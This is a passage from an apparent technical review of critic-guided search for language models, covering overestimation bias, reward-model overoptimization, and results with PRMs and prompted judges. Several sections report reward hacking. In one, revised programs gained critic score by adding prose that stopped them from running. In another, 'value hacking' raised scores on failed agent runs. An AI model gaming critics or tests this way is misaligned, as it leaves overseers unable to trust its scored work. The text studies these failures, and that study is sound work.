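*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how many candidates are worth comparing. In its model, a search step has *n* candidates, and the true quality of the single correct one exceeds that of the others by Δ. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation σ for all candidates.

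The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, while the wrong ones get *n* − 1 draws between them. The luckiest wrong candidate therefore scores above its true quality by about

$$B \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

Once *B* is larger than Δ, the best wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. Setting *B* equal to Δ and solving for *n* gives the largest useful pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

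The limit is about 2.6 candidates when the gap is as large as the noise (Δ/σ = 1), 8.4 when Δ/σ is 2, and 91 when it is 3. The beam search that Dalal and colleagues use gives each of *k* paths *k* continuations, so a width of *k* means *k*² candidates, and these limits correspond to widths of 1, 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the critic thus allows a much wider search, and Dalal and colleagues advise improving the critic before widening the beam.

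The formula overestimates the bias for small pools, because the square-root expression approaches the true expected maximum slowly. For 15 wrong candidates it gives a bias of 2.33σ, while the exact value is about 1.74σ. When Δ/σ is 2, the exact bias reaches the gap at about 28 candidates instead of 8. Dalal and colleagues also describe search as guaranteed to help up to the limit, but their upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice is 100% at the limit, so it provides no guarantee there.

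### Perplexity and a trained step scorer

They tested the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a model's text is according to that model's own predictions. It needs no training or judging prompt, so it is neither a PRM nor a prompted judge. The other was a trained PRM called MathShepherd. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard errors across subjects and three random seeds. At width 1, the model writes only one solution, so the scorer has no alternatives to choose from.

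| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With perplexity, widening the beam left Qwen unchanged and lowered Llama by 5.4 points and Mistral by 3.9. With the PRM, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The decline is only about one and a half times the combined standard error for Llama and less for Mistral, so perplexity may have been useless here rather than harmful. Each gain with the PRM is about twice its combined standard error.

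Dalal and colleagues never measured Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred from the results that perplexity supports a width of 1 and the PRM a width of at least 4. The experiment therefore can't confirm the formula. It shows only that a better scorer supports a wider search, which almost any theory would predict. It also didn't reach the width at which the PRM's own errors start to hurt the results. At width 4, one subject with one seed already took about a week on a single A100 GPU.

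In their case study of Mistral on biology questions, the search often chose between paths with close scores. In one selection from 12 candidates, a path to the wrong answer outscored a path to the right one by 0.009. Across 2,770 selections, the top two candidates were within 0.1 of each other 44.3% of the time. They also collected 25 questions that a single sample answered correctly and the width-4 search got wrong, and report that the search's wrong answers consistently had the higher scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that looks for high scores will usually return higher-scoring answers than a single sample, even on the questions where the search does better.

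### When the share of correct candidates stays fixed

The decline in this model depends on the assumption that there is only one correct candidate, however large the pool. A program that writes a correct lunch plan 30% of the time will produce about 19 correct plans in 64 attempts, and noise can raise their scores too. The highest of 19 noise draws averages 1.84σ and the highest of the other 45 averages about 2.2σ, so the wrong plans gain an advantage of less than 0.4σ from their greater number. That advantage would matter only if the quality gap between correct and wrong plans were very small.

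A short calculation shows that under these conditions more candidates never hurt. Let *p* be the fixed share of correct candidates, and let μ_c and μ_w be the true qualities of correct and wrong ones. With equal Gaussian noise, the odds that a candidate with score *r* is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}\left(r-\frac{\mu_c+\mu_w}{2}\right)\right]$$

The expression increases with *r*, so a higher score means a better chance of being correct. Adding candidates never lowers the top score, so it never lowers the chance that the winner is correct. With *p* at 30% and Δ/σ at 1, where the formula of Dalal and colleagues gives a limit of fewer than three candidates, the top-scoring candidate is correct about 62% of the time with eight candidates and 82% with 64.

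Dalal and colleagues present the single correct candidate as a worst case, and say that the true safe width may be larger than their limit. But this worst case also lowers the baseline for the search. If only one candidate in 64 is correct, a random draw succeeds less than 2% of the time, and picking the top-scoring candidate still beats that. With equal and independent noise, the overestimation bias they describe makes the winning score misleading but doesn't make the search worse than a random draw.

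### What sits at the top of the scale

More search can lower task success only if high scores stop indicating good work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that when a system submits its top-scoring candidate, its success rate approaches the share of correct work at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. If that share is lower than the success rate with some smaller pool, success must fall at some point as more candidates are added to that pool.

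The highest-scoring plans can be mostly wrong if the critic's scores vary more for wrong plans than for correct ones. Suppose correct plans score 0.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, wrong plans score 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 30% of plans are correct. A plan that scores 0.7 is then correct about 62% of the time, but a plan that scores 1.0 is correct only about 2.5% of the time. The lowest-scoring plans are also mostly wrong.

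*UniScale* (2026), a method that chooses models and search settings together, provides some sign of this in practice. It analyses a verifier's scores on 105,840 samples from 210 questions and describes the scores of wrong answers as spread out by the verifier's uncertainty, not consistently too high. Top scores become untrustworthy when the scores of wrong answers are widely spread, although *UniScale* treats the pattern as reassuring. The verifier did rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 81% of the time, but that is an average over all pairs, so it is weak evidence of how well the verifier ranks the few candidates that a large search would pick.

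Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are uncommon but not very rare, has a milder effect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error rather than good work. As the required score rises, the average quality of the selected work falls back to that of a random draw, but no lower. If the error's tails are light enough and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality keeps growing.

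The theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires the error to be independent of quality, and an error that only averages to zero at each level of quality is not enough. In their counterexample, the score is exact for unusually good or bad work, but for ordinary work, with quality between −1 and 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 then almost never comes from work of quality 6, because ordinary work with a large error is far more common. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected work tends to 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the ordinary range, but either way average quality stops growing however high the score.

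Heavy-tailed errors are probably not the main problem for the critics in this kind of search. A score between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by a huge amount. Kwa and colleagues examined two trained reward models with unbounded scores, and even those scores mostly looked light-tailed. They suspect that the declines others have measured come from errors that depend on quality, where features that raise the score also make the work worse.

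### A few impressive mistakes

A critic's systematic errors can do damage even when they favour only a few bad candidates. Suppose a program writes lunch plans and a critic scores them with no random noise. Correct plans make up 30% of the total and score 0.8. Plainly wrong plans make up 68% and score 0.5. The remaining 2% are wrong but impressive, perhaps because they claim to have confirmed the weather, and they score 0.95.

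If the system returns the highest-scoring of *n* plans, it succeeds when the pool has no impressive mistake and at least one correct plan. The chance of no impressive mistake is 0.98ⁿ, which includes the 0.68ⁿ chance that every plan is plainly wrong, so

$$\text{success} = 0.98^{\,n} - 0.68^{\,n}$$

| Candidates | At least one correct plan | Task success | Mean winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.60 |
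| 4 | 76% | 71% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 94% | 81% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 72% | 0.84 |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 27% | 0.91 |

At first, adding candidates mainly raises the chance of finding a correct plan. After about eight, the pool nearly always contains one, and each extra candidate mostly adds another chance of a wrong plan that the critic scores highly. With 60 or more candidates, the search does worse than picking one plan at random. The mean winning score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only that score would think the search was steadily improving.

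This critic is excellent by ordinary standards, ranking a correct plan above a wrong one in 97% of pairs. Improving it further helps less than one might hope. If the share of impressive mistakes falls from 2% to 1%, and plainly wrong plans make up the difference, the best pool size rises only from 8 to 10 and the peak success rate from 81% to 88%.

Success also falls only because the system always picks the top-scoring plan. If it instead chose at random among all plans scoring above 0.7, 30 out of every 32 accepted plans would be correct, and success would rise to about 94% and stay there. Iyengar proves that success under this rule never falls as the pool grows, provided the candidates are independent and the error rates stay the same. Success levels off at the share of accepted candidates that are correct. However, the designer needs to know where to set the threshold, and in this example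 a threshold of 0.9 would give very poor results.

Wrong answers that most judges accept are not rare, at least on the competition problems in MATH-500. Iyengar reanalysed published verdicts from eight prompted judges on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to these problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, the judges accepted 51% of the wrong answers and 93% of the correct ones. The judges only accepted or rejected each answer, so their verdicts don't show how many wrong answers would outscore every correct one.

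Iyengar also tested top-score selection with Weaver, which combines the outputs of many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when selecting by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

Outcome checks can also accept wrong answers. The original tests in the HumanEval programming benchmark passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stricter set of tests determined which programs were wrong. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are harder to catch.

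### The best-of-N curve of 2022

The standard measurement of this rise and fall comes from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used trained reward models that score complete answers, not PRMs or prompted judges. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human labeller with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. For each prompt, a language model wrote *n* answers, the proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

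To express how hard the selection pushes, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the original one. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula, and they took its square root as the distance *d*:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The gold reward, measured from a starting point of zero, then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

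where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls. Because *d* grows so slowly, a large change in *n* is a small step along the curve. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises it only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, so the agreement they found there was a real prediction.

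The gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. Selection improved the answers of a 6-billion-parameter model less than those of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

Dalal and colleagues read this decline as a case of their overestimation bias. Gao and colleagues' own analysis points elsewhere. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected gold reward rises in a straight line with the score, at a slope of

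$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of any increase in the score is real and half is noise. The slope is never negative, so this noise can shrink the gains but can't cause a fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

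Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment to test how much selection a given amount of training data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the number of training comparisons *M* grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward grew in line with √(ln *M*), a term that rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase. The slow growth is more certain than its exact form, since ln *M* fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. Their theory suggests that the useful number of answers can grow at most roughly in proportion to the training data. A prompted judge has no such training set, so the law can't be used to calculate a limit for it.

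### Errors over many steps

A critic can choose wrongly only once per task in best-of-N, but it can do so at every step of a beam search, which can't recover a path it has dropped. Suppose that a beam with at least one viable partial solution has a 95% chance of still having one after the next step. The chance that it still has one after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and after 20 steps it is about 36%. To reach 90% after ten steps, the chance at each step would need to be about 99%.

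In tree search, the critic also scores many more candidates. A beam of width 4 with four continuations per path produces 16 nodes at each step, or about 160 over ten steps. If 2% of nodes are mistakes that the critic scores highly, the chance of at least one is 28% among 16 nodes and 96% among 160.

One such node doesn't ruin the beam immediately, because the other three places are still open. Dalal and colleagues defend their limit in a similar way, noting that a beam loses the correct path only when at least *k* wrong candidates outscore it. But the nodes below a mistake often inherit it. If a plan falsely claims to have confirmed the weather, all four of its continuations contain the same claim. If the critic gives each of them 0.95, they take all four places at the next step, and every viable plan is gone. Best-of-N doesn't multiply a mistake this way, because each complete plan is an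 independent attempt.

### Averages and maxima in MCTS

MCTS has some protection that beam search lacks, because it passes average scores up the tree. Suppose the forecast branch has 10 scored leaves that are truly worth 0.6 each, the garden branch has 50 that are truly worth 0.5 each, and the critic's random error again has a standard deviation of 0.15. The averages will be close to 0.60 and 0.50, so the forecast branch leads. If the search instead passed up the highest leaf score, the forecast branch would get about 0.83 and the garden branch about 0.84. The worse branch would match or slightly beat the better one only because the search had scored more of its leaves.

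When scores are exact, as with a reliable outcome check, the maximum is the right summary of a branch because a branch is worth as much as its best plan. An average would penalise the branch for containing bad plans that nobody would choose. The average is safer when scores are noisy.

But averaging gives only partial protection, because MCTS doesn't sample its leaves evenly. The selection rule sends more visits to nodes that have scored well, so a branch's average drifts towards the scores of its highest-scoring leaves. Averaging also doesn't remove systematic error. A deterministic critic such as SPIRAL's gives the same finished plan the same score on every visit, so a plan wrongly scored 0.95 still averages 0.95 after a hundred visits.

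The visit counts then make the mistake look well supported. Suppose a correct branch always scores 0.8 and an impressive mistake always scores 0.95. Under the selection rule given at the start, with *C* at √2, the mistaken branch gets roughly 63% of the first 50 visits, 82% of the first 1,000 and 95% of the first 10,000. The algorithm is converging on the branch the critic scores higher, as its theorem guarantees.

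Asking such a critic again doesn't help either, and Iyengar proves the same for majority votes. Disagreement between different judges sometimes helps. Making nine calls to randomly chosen judges instead of one raised success on GPQA by up to 4.8 points, but changed it by at most 0.3 points on MATH-500, where many wrong answers convinced most of the judges.

More visits can correct for a deterministic critic's error if they reach new nodes that it judges more accurately. Suppose the critic overrates "booked the garden" because it wrongly assumes Saturday will be dry. If a simulated guest then asks about the rain, the critic may give low scores to every node after that, which lowers the branch's average. If the simulator also assumes a dry Saturday, the critic repeats its error at every node below and the average stays high.

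## What happened to task success in experiments with critic-guided search?

Critic-guided search raised task success in several experiments, most clearly when developers had trained the critic on outcomes from similar tasks. In other experiments it did no better than writing a few complete answers and picking one, and sometimes it did worse.

### Gains on agent tasks

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained reward models with a prompted judge on nine multi-step agent tasks, including online shopping, household errands in a text world, text games and tool use. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the actions and was also the base model for every critic. The main comparison used best-of-5.

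The "explicit" reward model is a PRM. Xia and colleagues ran MCTS on three of the tasks, had the agent finish the task several times from each new node, and trained the model to predict the average reward of those attempts. The "implicit" model learned only from the rewards of complete attempts. It scores a step by comparing the action's probability under the trained model and the original one. The prompted judge had no extra training.

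The table shows average scores out of 100, which for most tasks measure the share of the task completed. "Greedy" means a single attempt in which the model always outputs its most probable next token.

| Method | All nine tasks | Science experiments | Maze | Tool queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no critic | 52.7 | 48.5 | 52.0 | 76.1 |
| Best-of-5, explicit model | 61.5 | 50.1 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
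| Best-of-5, implicit model | 54.7 | 35.4 | 68.0 | 81.2 |
| Best-of-5, prompted judge | 52.1 | 29.3 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
| Beam search, explicit model | 63.3 | 51.7 | 72.0 | 79.3 |

The judge did best of all on tool queries but lost 19 points on the simulated science experiments. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model of this size can't guide the search effectively without reward training. The comparison slightly disadvantages the judge, because randomly sampled attempts are often worse than a greedy one. The paper's main results don't include a random pick from the five, so the judge may have beaten a random pick and still fallen short of the greedy attempt. Either way, five attempts and a judge did no better for a user than one attempt.

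The beam search kept five partial attempts and sampled five actions from each, so the PRM scored up to 25 candidates at every step. The average score was 1.8 points higher than with best-of-5, but scores fell on four of the nine tasks. Xia and colleagues did not run the prompted judge inside the beam search, so their results don't show how well it would score unfinished attempts.

The PRM also raised the overall scores of other models. Although the PRM was trained only on an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts, best-of-5 raised Llama-3-70B's overall score from 62.4 to 74.9. Qwen2.5-14B's overall score rose from 52.1 to 59.3, but its score on tool queries fell from 80.0 to 48.3. So a critic that helps one model on a task can lower another's score on the same task. The PRM made little difference outside agent tasks. On GSM8K, greedy decoding solved 81.1% of the problems and best-of-5 solved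 79.1%.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) reports larger relative gains on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. The agent edits files and runs commands inside a container whose state a program can't reliably save or copy, which rules out MCTS because it has to return to earlier states. The paper instead uses *one-step lookahead*, in which the model proposes four actions at each step, a critic scores them before any of them runs, and the agent runs the highest-scoring one.

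The critic is Llama 3.1 70B, trained on 80,000 attempts. It is a process reward model (PRM) that estimates value, so it predicts from a partial attempt whether the attempt will eventually succeed. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B proposed the actions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a random subset of 50. An agent that failed to submit a solution could start again up to ten times.

| Method | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
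|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no critic | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Lookahead | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Critic picks one of five attempts | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Lookahead, then critic picks one of five | 40.0 | 40.0 |

With Qwen, the standard errors of the first two results are about one point, so the gain from lookahead is far larger than the variation between runs. The design also isolates the critic's effect well, because choosing at random among four sampled actions is equivalent to sampling one action at the same temperature. The extra candidates therefore can't help unless the critic's scores carry information. GPT-4o also improved, even though the critic's training data contained none of its attempts. The Qwen agent solved 40.8% of the full benchmark with eight candidate actions per step and 15 attempts per problem.

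The ablations of LATS and SPIRAL described earlier also found gains from prompted judges, though under conditions that favoured the judge.

### How accurate must a critic be for a tree to pay?

A critic that is good enough to choose among complete answers may still be too weak to guide a tree. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this with CodeLlama-13B, which wrote database queries for questions in plain English and Python programs for GSM8K problems. They compared three ways of using a critic:

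- Re-ranking is best-of-N with five complete programs.
- Iterative correction has the model revise the highest-scoring program, for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search extends the highest-scoring partial program, completes it several times, and scores each new step by its best completion.

Chen and colleagues first simulated critics of different quality. Each simulated critic computes the right score from the known answer, then returns that score with probability τ and one minus the score otherwise. With τ at 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction. At 0.9 its results improved sharply and it began to beat them. They conclude that tree search and iterative correction need a critic with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on re-ranking.

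The 90% figure depends on the kind of errors the simulation introduces. On the arithmetic problems, a flipped score gives a wrong program the same full mark as a correct one. With τ at 0.9, an average of four out of every 40 wrong completions get full marks. Because the search keeps the maximum score instead of the average, one such error is enough to promote a bad step. A real critic's errors may be smaller, but they are likely to recur on similar programs, whereas the simulated errors are independent.

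The real critics were prompted judges and fine-tuned models. Each judged whether a program was correct, and its probability of answering "Yes" was the score. On Spider, a set of database questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the correct query above a wrong one in 67.0% of pairs. On Bird, a harder set, CodeLlama-13B did so in 49.4% of pairs, no better than chance. In half of the 50 Bird errors that Chen and colleagues examined, CodeLlama had given the higher score to a query that would not run.

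They therefore gave every program that didn't run a score of zero and showed the critic the results of those that did. GPT-3.5's accuracy on pairs rose to 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Critic | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, correction | Spider, tree | Bird, re-ranking | Bird, correction | Bird, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
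| GPT-3.5 alone | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with execution | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B with execution | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Perfect scores from known answers | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |

A single greedy query was correct 62.3% of the time on Spider and 16.0% on Bird. On Spider, all three methods did worse than the greedy query when GPT-3.5 judged the queries without running them. Running the queries improved the results more than changing the search method did. Tree search never beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin with a real critic, and it was far slower. With GPT-3.5 and execution results, it took 263 seconds per Bird question, compared with 18 for re-ranking.

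GPT-3.5 with execution reached the 90% accuracy mark on Spider, but tree search still scored one point below re-ranking. This is probably partly because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set of finished programs, while a search keeps generating new programs and favors those the critic rates highly. High accuracy on a fixed set therefore doesn't guarantee that tree search will help. These results are from 2024, and the model that wrote the programs had 13 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

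*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers more models in its benchmark, JETTS. It tests ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on responses from eight models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges fall between the two kinds of critic because they take written instructions, as a prompted judge does, but their developers fine-tuned them to evaluate responses. None was designed to score partial solutions.

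Because the writing models differ so much in ability, JETTS measures how much of the possible improvement a judge achieves:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here *p*_judge is task success when the judge chooses, *p*_greedy is the success of a single greedy answer, and *p*_oracle is the success of a perfect choice from the same candidates. If greedy answers are right 60% of the time and a perfect choice would be right 90% of the time, an *h* of 0.1 means the judge's choices are right 63% of the time. A negative *h* means the system would have done better using the greedy answer.

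In the beam search on mathematics and programming problems, the judge compared ten partial solutions at each step and kept five. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, had an *h* of 0.138, compared with 0.195 for a PRM with 7 billion parameters and −0.139 for random choice. The PRM also helped with programming, although its training data was mathematical. Training on intermediate steps thus mattered more here than a tenfold difference in size.

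The judges' difficulty with unfinished work explains only part of the gap. In another version of the experiment, the writing model completed each partial solution before the judge evaluated it. Seven of the ten judges then did better on mathematics, but on programming five improved and five got worse.

The judges were more competitive at choosing among ten complete responses, where the best judge had an *h* of 0.177 and the best outcome reward model had 0.113. These averages include instruction-following tasks, on which judges did best, so they aren't comparable with the beam-search figures. On GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. Choosing with an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and a judging prompt worked about as well as taking the greedy answer. Judges about a tenth the size of the model that generated the responses tended to make its math results worse.

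### How a wider beam loses viable solutions

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that critic-guided search can lose its advantage over repeated sampling and fall behind it as the search grows. They compared beam search guided by a critic with repeated sampling, in which a model writes independent solutions without a critic. Fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B wrote solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The two trained critics were a PRM, which predicts whether a step is correct, and a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

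The search kept *b* partial solutions and considered eight continuations of each, so it finished with *b* complete solutions. Yu and colleagues compared these with *b* independent samples on *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of the *b* solutions is correct.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search with one path had coverage more than 20 points higher than a single sample. At 16 paths, its coverage was lower than that of repeated sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-model-guided search at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

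The reversal was larger on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath and 32 paths, search guided by the value model trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest MATH level and by 23.9 on the hardest. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data, the deficit there grew to 32.8 points. With the PRM, the deficit on the hardest level was 37.8 points, and leaving that level out of training made little difference. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy labels in the PRM's training data may be one reason it did worse than the value model.

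The beam search generated about eight times as many steps as repeated sampling to produce the same number of finished solutions, so it used more computation. If both methods had used the same amount of computation, the beam search's early lead would have been smaller and its later deficit larger.

Coverage, however, is useful only if something can recognise the correct answer. Iyengar cites samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached 98% coverage on MATH, while a majority vote among them was right about 43% of the time. The reversal therefore matters most for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can check every finished attempt. A user who needs one answer and has no checker might still prefer the search.

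To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every selection step in searches that used the value model, kept eight partial solutions and considered 64 candidates. They had the writing model complete each candidate four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if at least one completion reached the correct answer. They attributed a failure to selection if the value model discarded all the viable candidates at some step, and to generation if the writing model produced no viable candidates. Selection accounted for between 77% and 89% of the failures.

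Some of the discarded candidates may have had little chance of success, because a partial solution from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 56% chance of counting as viable after 16 completions. But the critic still chose poorly, since it filled all eight places with candidates that never succeeded in those trials. The losses were most common where few candidates were viable, which is where a search most needs guidance.

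A separate test covered only the first step. As the number of candidates grew to 256, more problems had at least one viable first step, but the share of problems where the critic kept a viable one rose only slightly, stayed flat, or fell. This matches the earlier example of a few high-scoring mistakes. It doesn't contradict the PRM gains reported by Dalal and colleagues, who used beams no wider than four.

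Relying less on the critic's exact ranking helped. Yu and colleagues replaced strict selection with a random draw in which higher-scoring candidates had better chances. At a middle setting, this increased the share of selection steps that kept a viable candidate by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 5.4 on MATH. They also tried completing each partial solution once and having the critic score the result. This helped most when they ignored the unfinished version's score, but the gains were still only 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. They tested both changes on individual selection steps and don't report how many more problems a full search would solve.

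### Rising scores on failed software runs

A critic's score can rise even when a search is failing. Zainullina and colleagues tracked their critic's average score during successful and failed runs. Successful runs scored higher, and the gap widened as the runs went on. But failed runs scored higher with lookahead than without it, which they call "value hacking".

Nebius' 2025 follow-up to its earlier experiment, *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, describes the effect as predicted values growing without meaningful improvements in outcomes. That description is too strong for the earlier experiment as a whole, where lookahead raised the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%, and can apply only to the runs that still failed.

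Even for those runs, higher scores don't prove that the agent exploited the critic. At every step, lookahead chooses the action with the highest of four scores, which raises the average score of the chosen actions by about one standard deviation if the differences are pure noise. Some failed runs may also have come closer to a working fix, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Separating these explanations would require an independent measure of how good the failed fixes were.

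The gap between the critic's scores for successful and failed runs also exaggerates how well it can choose between attempts at the same problem. A small gap existed before the agent had acted, which suggests the critic could distinguish easy problems from hard ones by their descriptions. Iyengar measured a similar effect on SWE-bench Verified, where another scorer ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one 79% of the time across all problems, but 75% of the time when both attempts were for the same problem.

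Results from lookahead stopped improving at about eight candidate actions per step. Zainullina and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the critic. They propose repeatedly retraining it on the misleading runs that the search finds, but report no results for this. In the follow-up, Nebius calls this retraining expensive and instead tries a critic that reasons before giving a verdict.

The researchers first prompted a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to label a finished run "good" or "bad". It recognised most of the successful runs but approved too many failed ones. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The model soon learned to answer "bad" every time, because most of the training runs were failures. Balancing the data stopped this, but the model still approved too many failed runs, so they added a penalty for doing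 so.

Each critic chose one of ten runs for each of the 50 software problems. Each score was the average of ten verdicts. The best critic was one trained with the penalty, and the worst reasoning critic was the one trained on balanced data without it. The prompted judge did about as well as another critic trained to avoid false approvals, although the two made opposite kinds of error. In another test, on runs from a different agent with a more capable model, the prompted judge did no better than random choice, and the critics trained with the penalty did slightly better than the rest.

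These results come from best-of-N selection among finished runs. Nebius did not use the reasoning critics in lookahead, so it is unknown whether they would reduce the rise in scores on failed runs.

More reasoning by the critic can't supply evidence that is missing from the run. In one case, the agent changed how a function is called and its own test passed, but a second function in another file needed the same change. The agent had never looked for that file, so the run contained no mention of it, and the critic confidently approved the fix.

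### When the model revises its work for the critic

The failures in beam search are misrankings, in which the critic discards a better candidate and keeps a worse one. A system that revises its work can compound the problem, because each round starts from the version the critic scored highest and the work can drift towards whatever the critic overrates.

The clearest example comes from Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. When asked to correct a program, CodeLlama-13B often copied it and added explanations in plain English. These explanations shared words with the problem, which raised the critic's score, but the result no longer ran as a program. With CodeLlama also as the prompted judge, iterative correction solved only 10.2% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for re-ranking and 39.4% for a single greedily decoded program.

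This is reward hacking as defined earlier. The model tended to add explanations, and the critic kept selecting the versions that had them. Scoring anything that wouldn't run as zero removed this advantage, and accuracy rose to 42.2%.

The damage was smaller with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Correction solved 37.0%, compared with 47.0% for re-ranking. GPT-3.5 was sometimes overconfident and gave the first program a score above 0.99. This partly protected the system, because it ended the loop before the model could add any prose.

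In other cases, iterative correction failed simply because the critic misranked queries over several rounds. On Spider, with the fine-tuned CodeLlama critic and execution results, re-ranking correctly answered 37 questions that iterative correction did not. In 29 of these, the critic had preferred a wrong query. In 15 of those 29, the system had already found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

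JETTS tested a more direct kind of influence by having the writing model revise its answer up to nine times in response to the judge's written critiques. The judge then chose among all the versions. Zhou and colleagues divided the resulting success rate by that of the better alternative, either a single greedy answer or a choice among ten independent ones. Every judge's average ratio was below 1, ranging from 0.941 to 0.996.

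They also read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges gave wrong answers high scores for being easy to follow, so the model got no signal to correct them. Others criticised correct answers for minor style issues, and the revision sometimes made a correct answer wrong. The writing models seldom went through many rounds of revision, and for Llama 3.1 8B, which revised the most, the judge's final choice was most often the original answer. The written comments in LATS, which helped slightly, came after the environment had reported a failure, so the model already had evidence that something needed fixing.

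### When the tests pass wrong programs

A search that uses unit tests instead of a critic can fail in a similar way. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep writing programs until one passes the tests. The tests in the HumanEval and MBPP programming benchmarks cover only part of the required behaviour, so some wrong programs pass. Writing more programs does not make a given wrong program less likely to pass, and therefore can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct.

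If a model writes a correct program with probability *p*, every correct program passes, and a wrong one passes with probability *f*, that share is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

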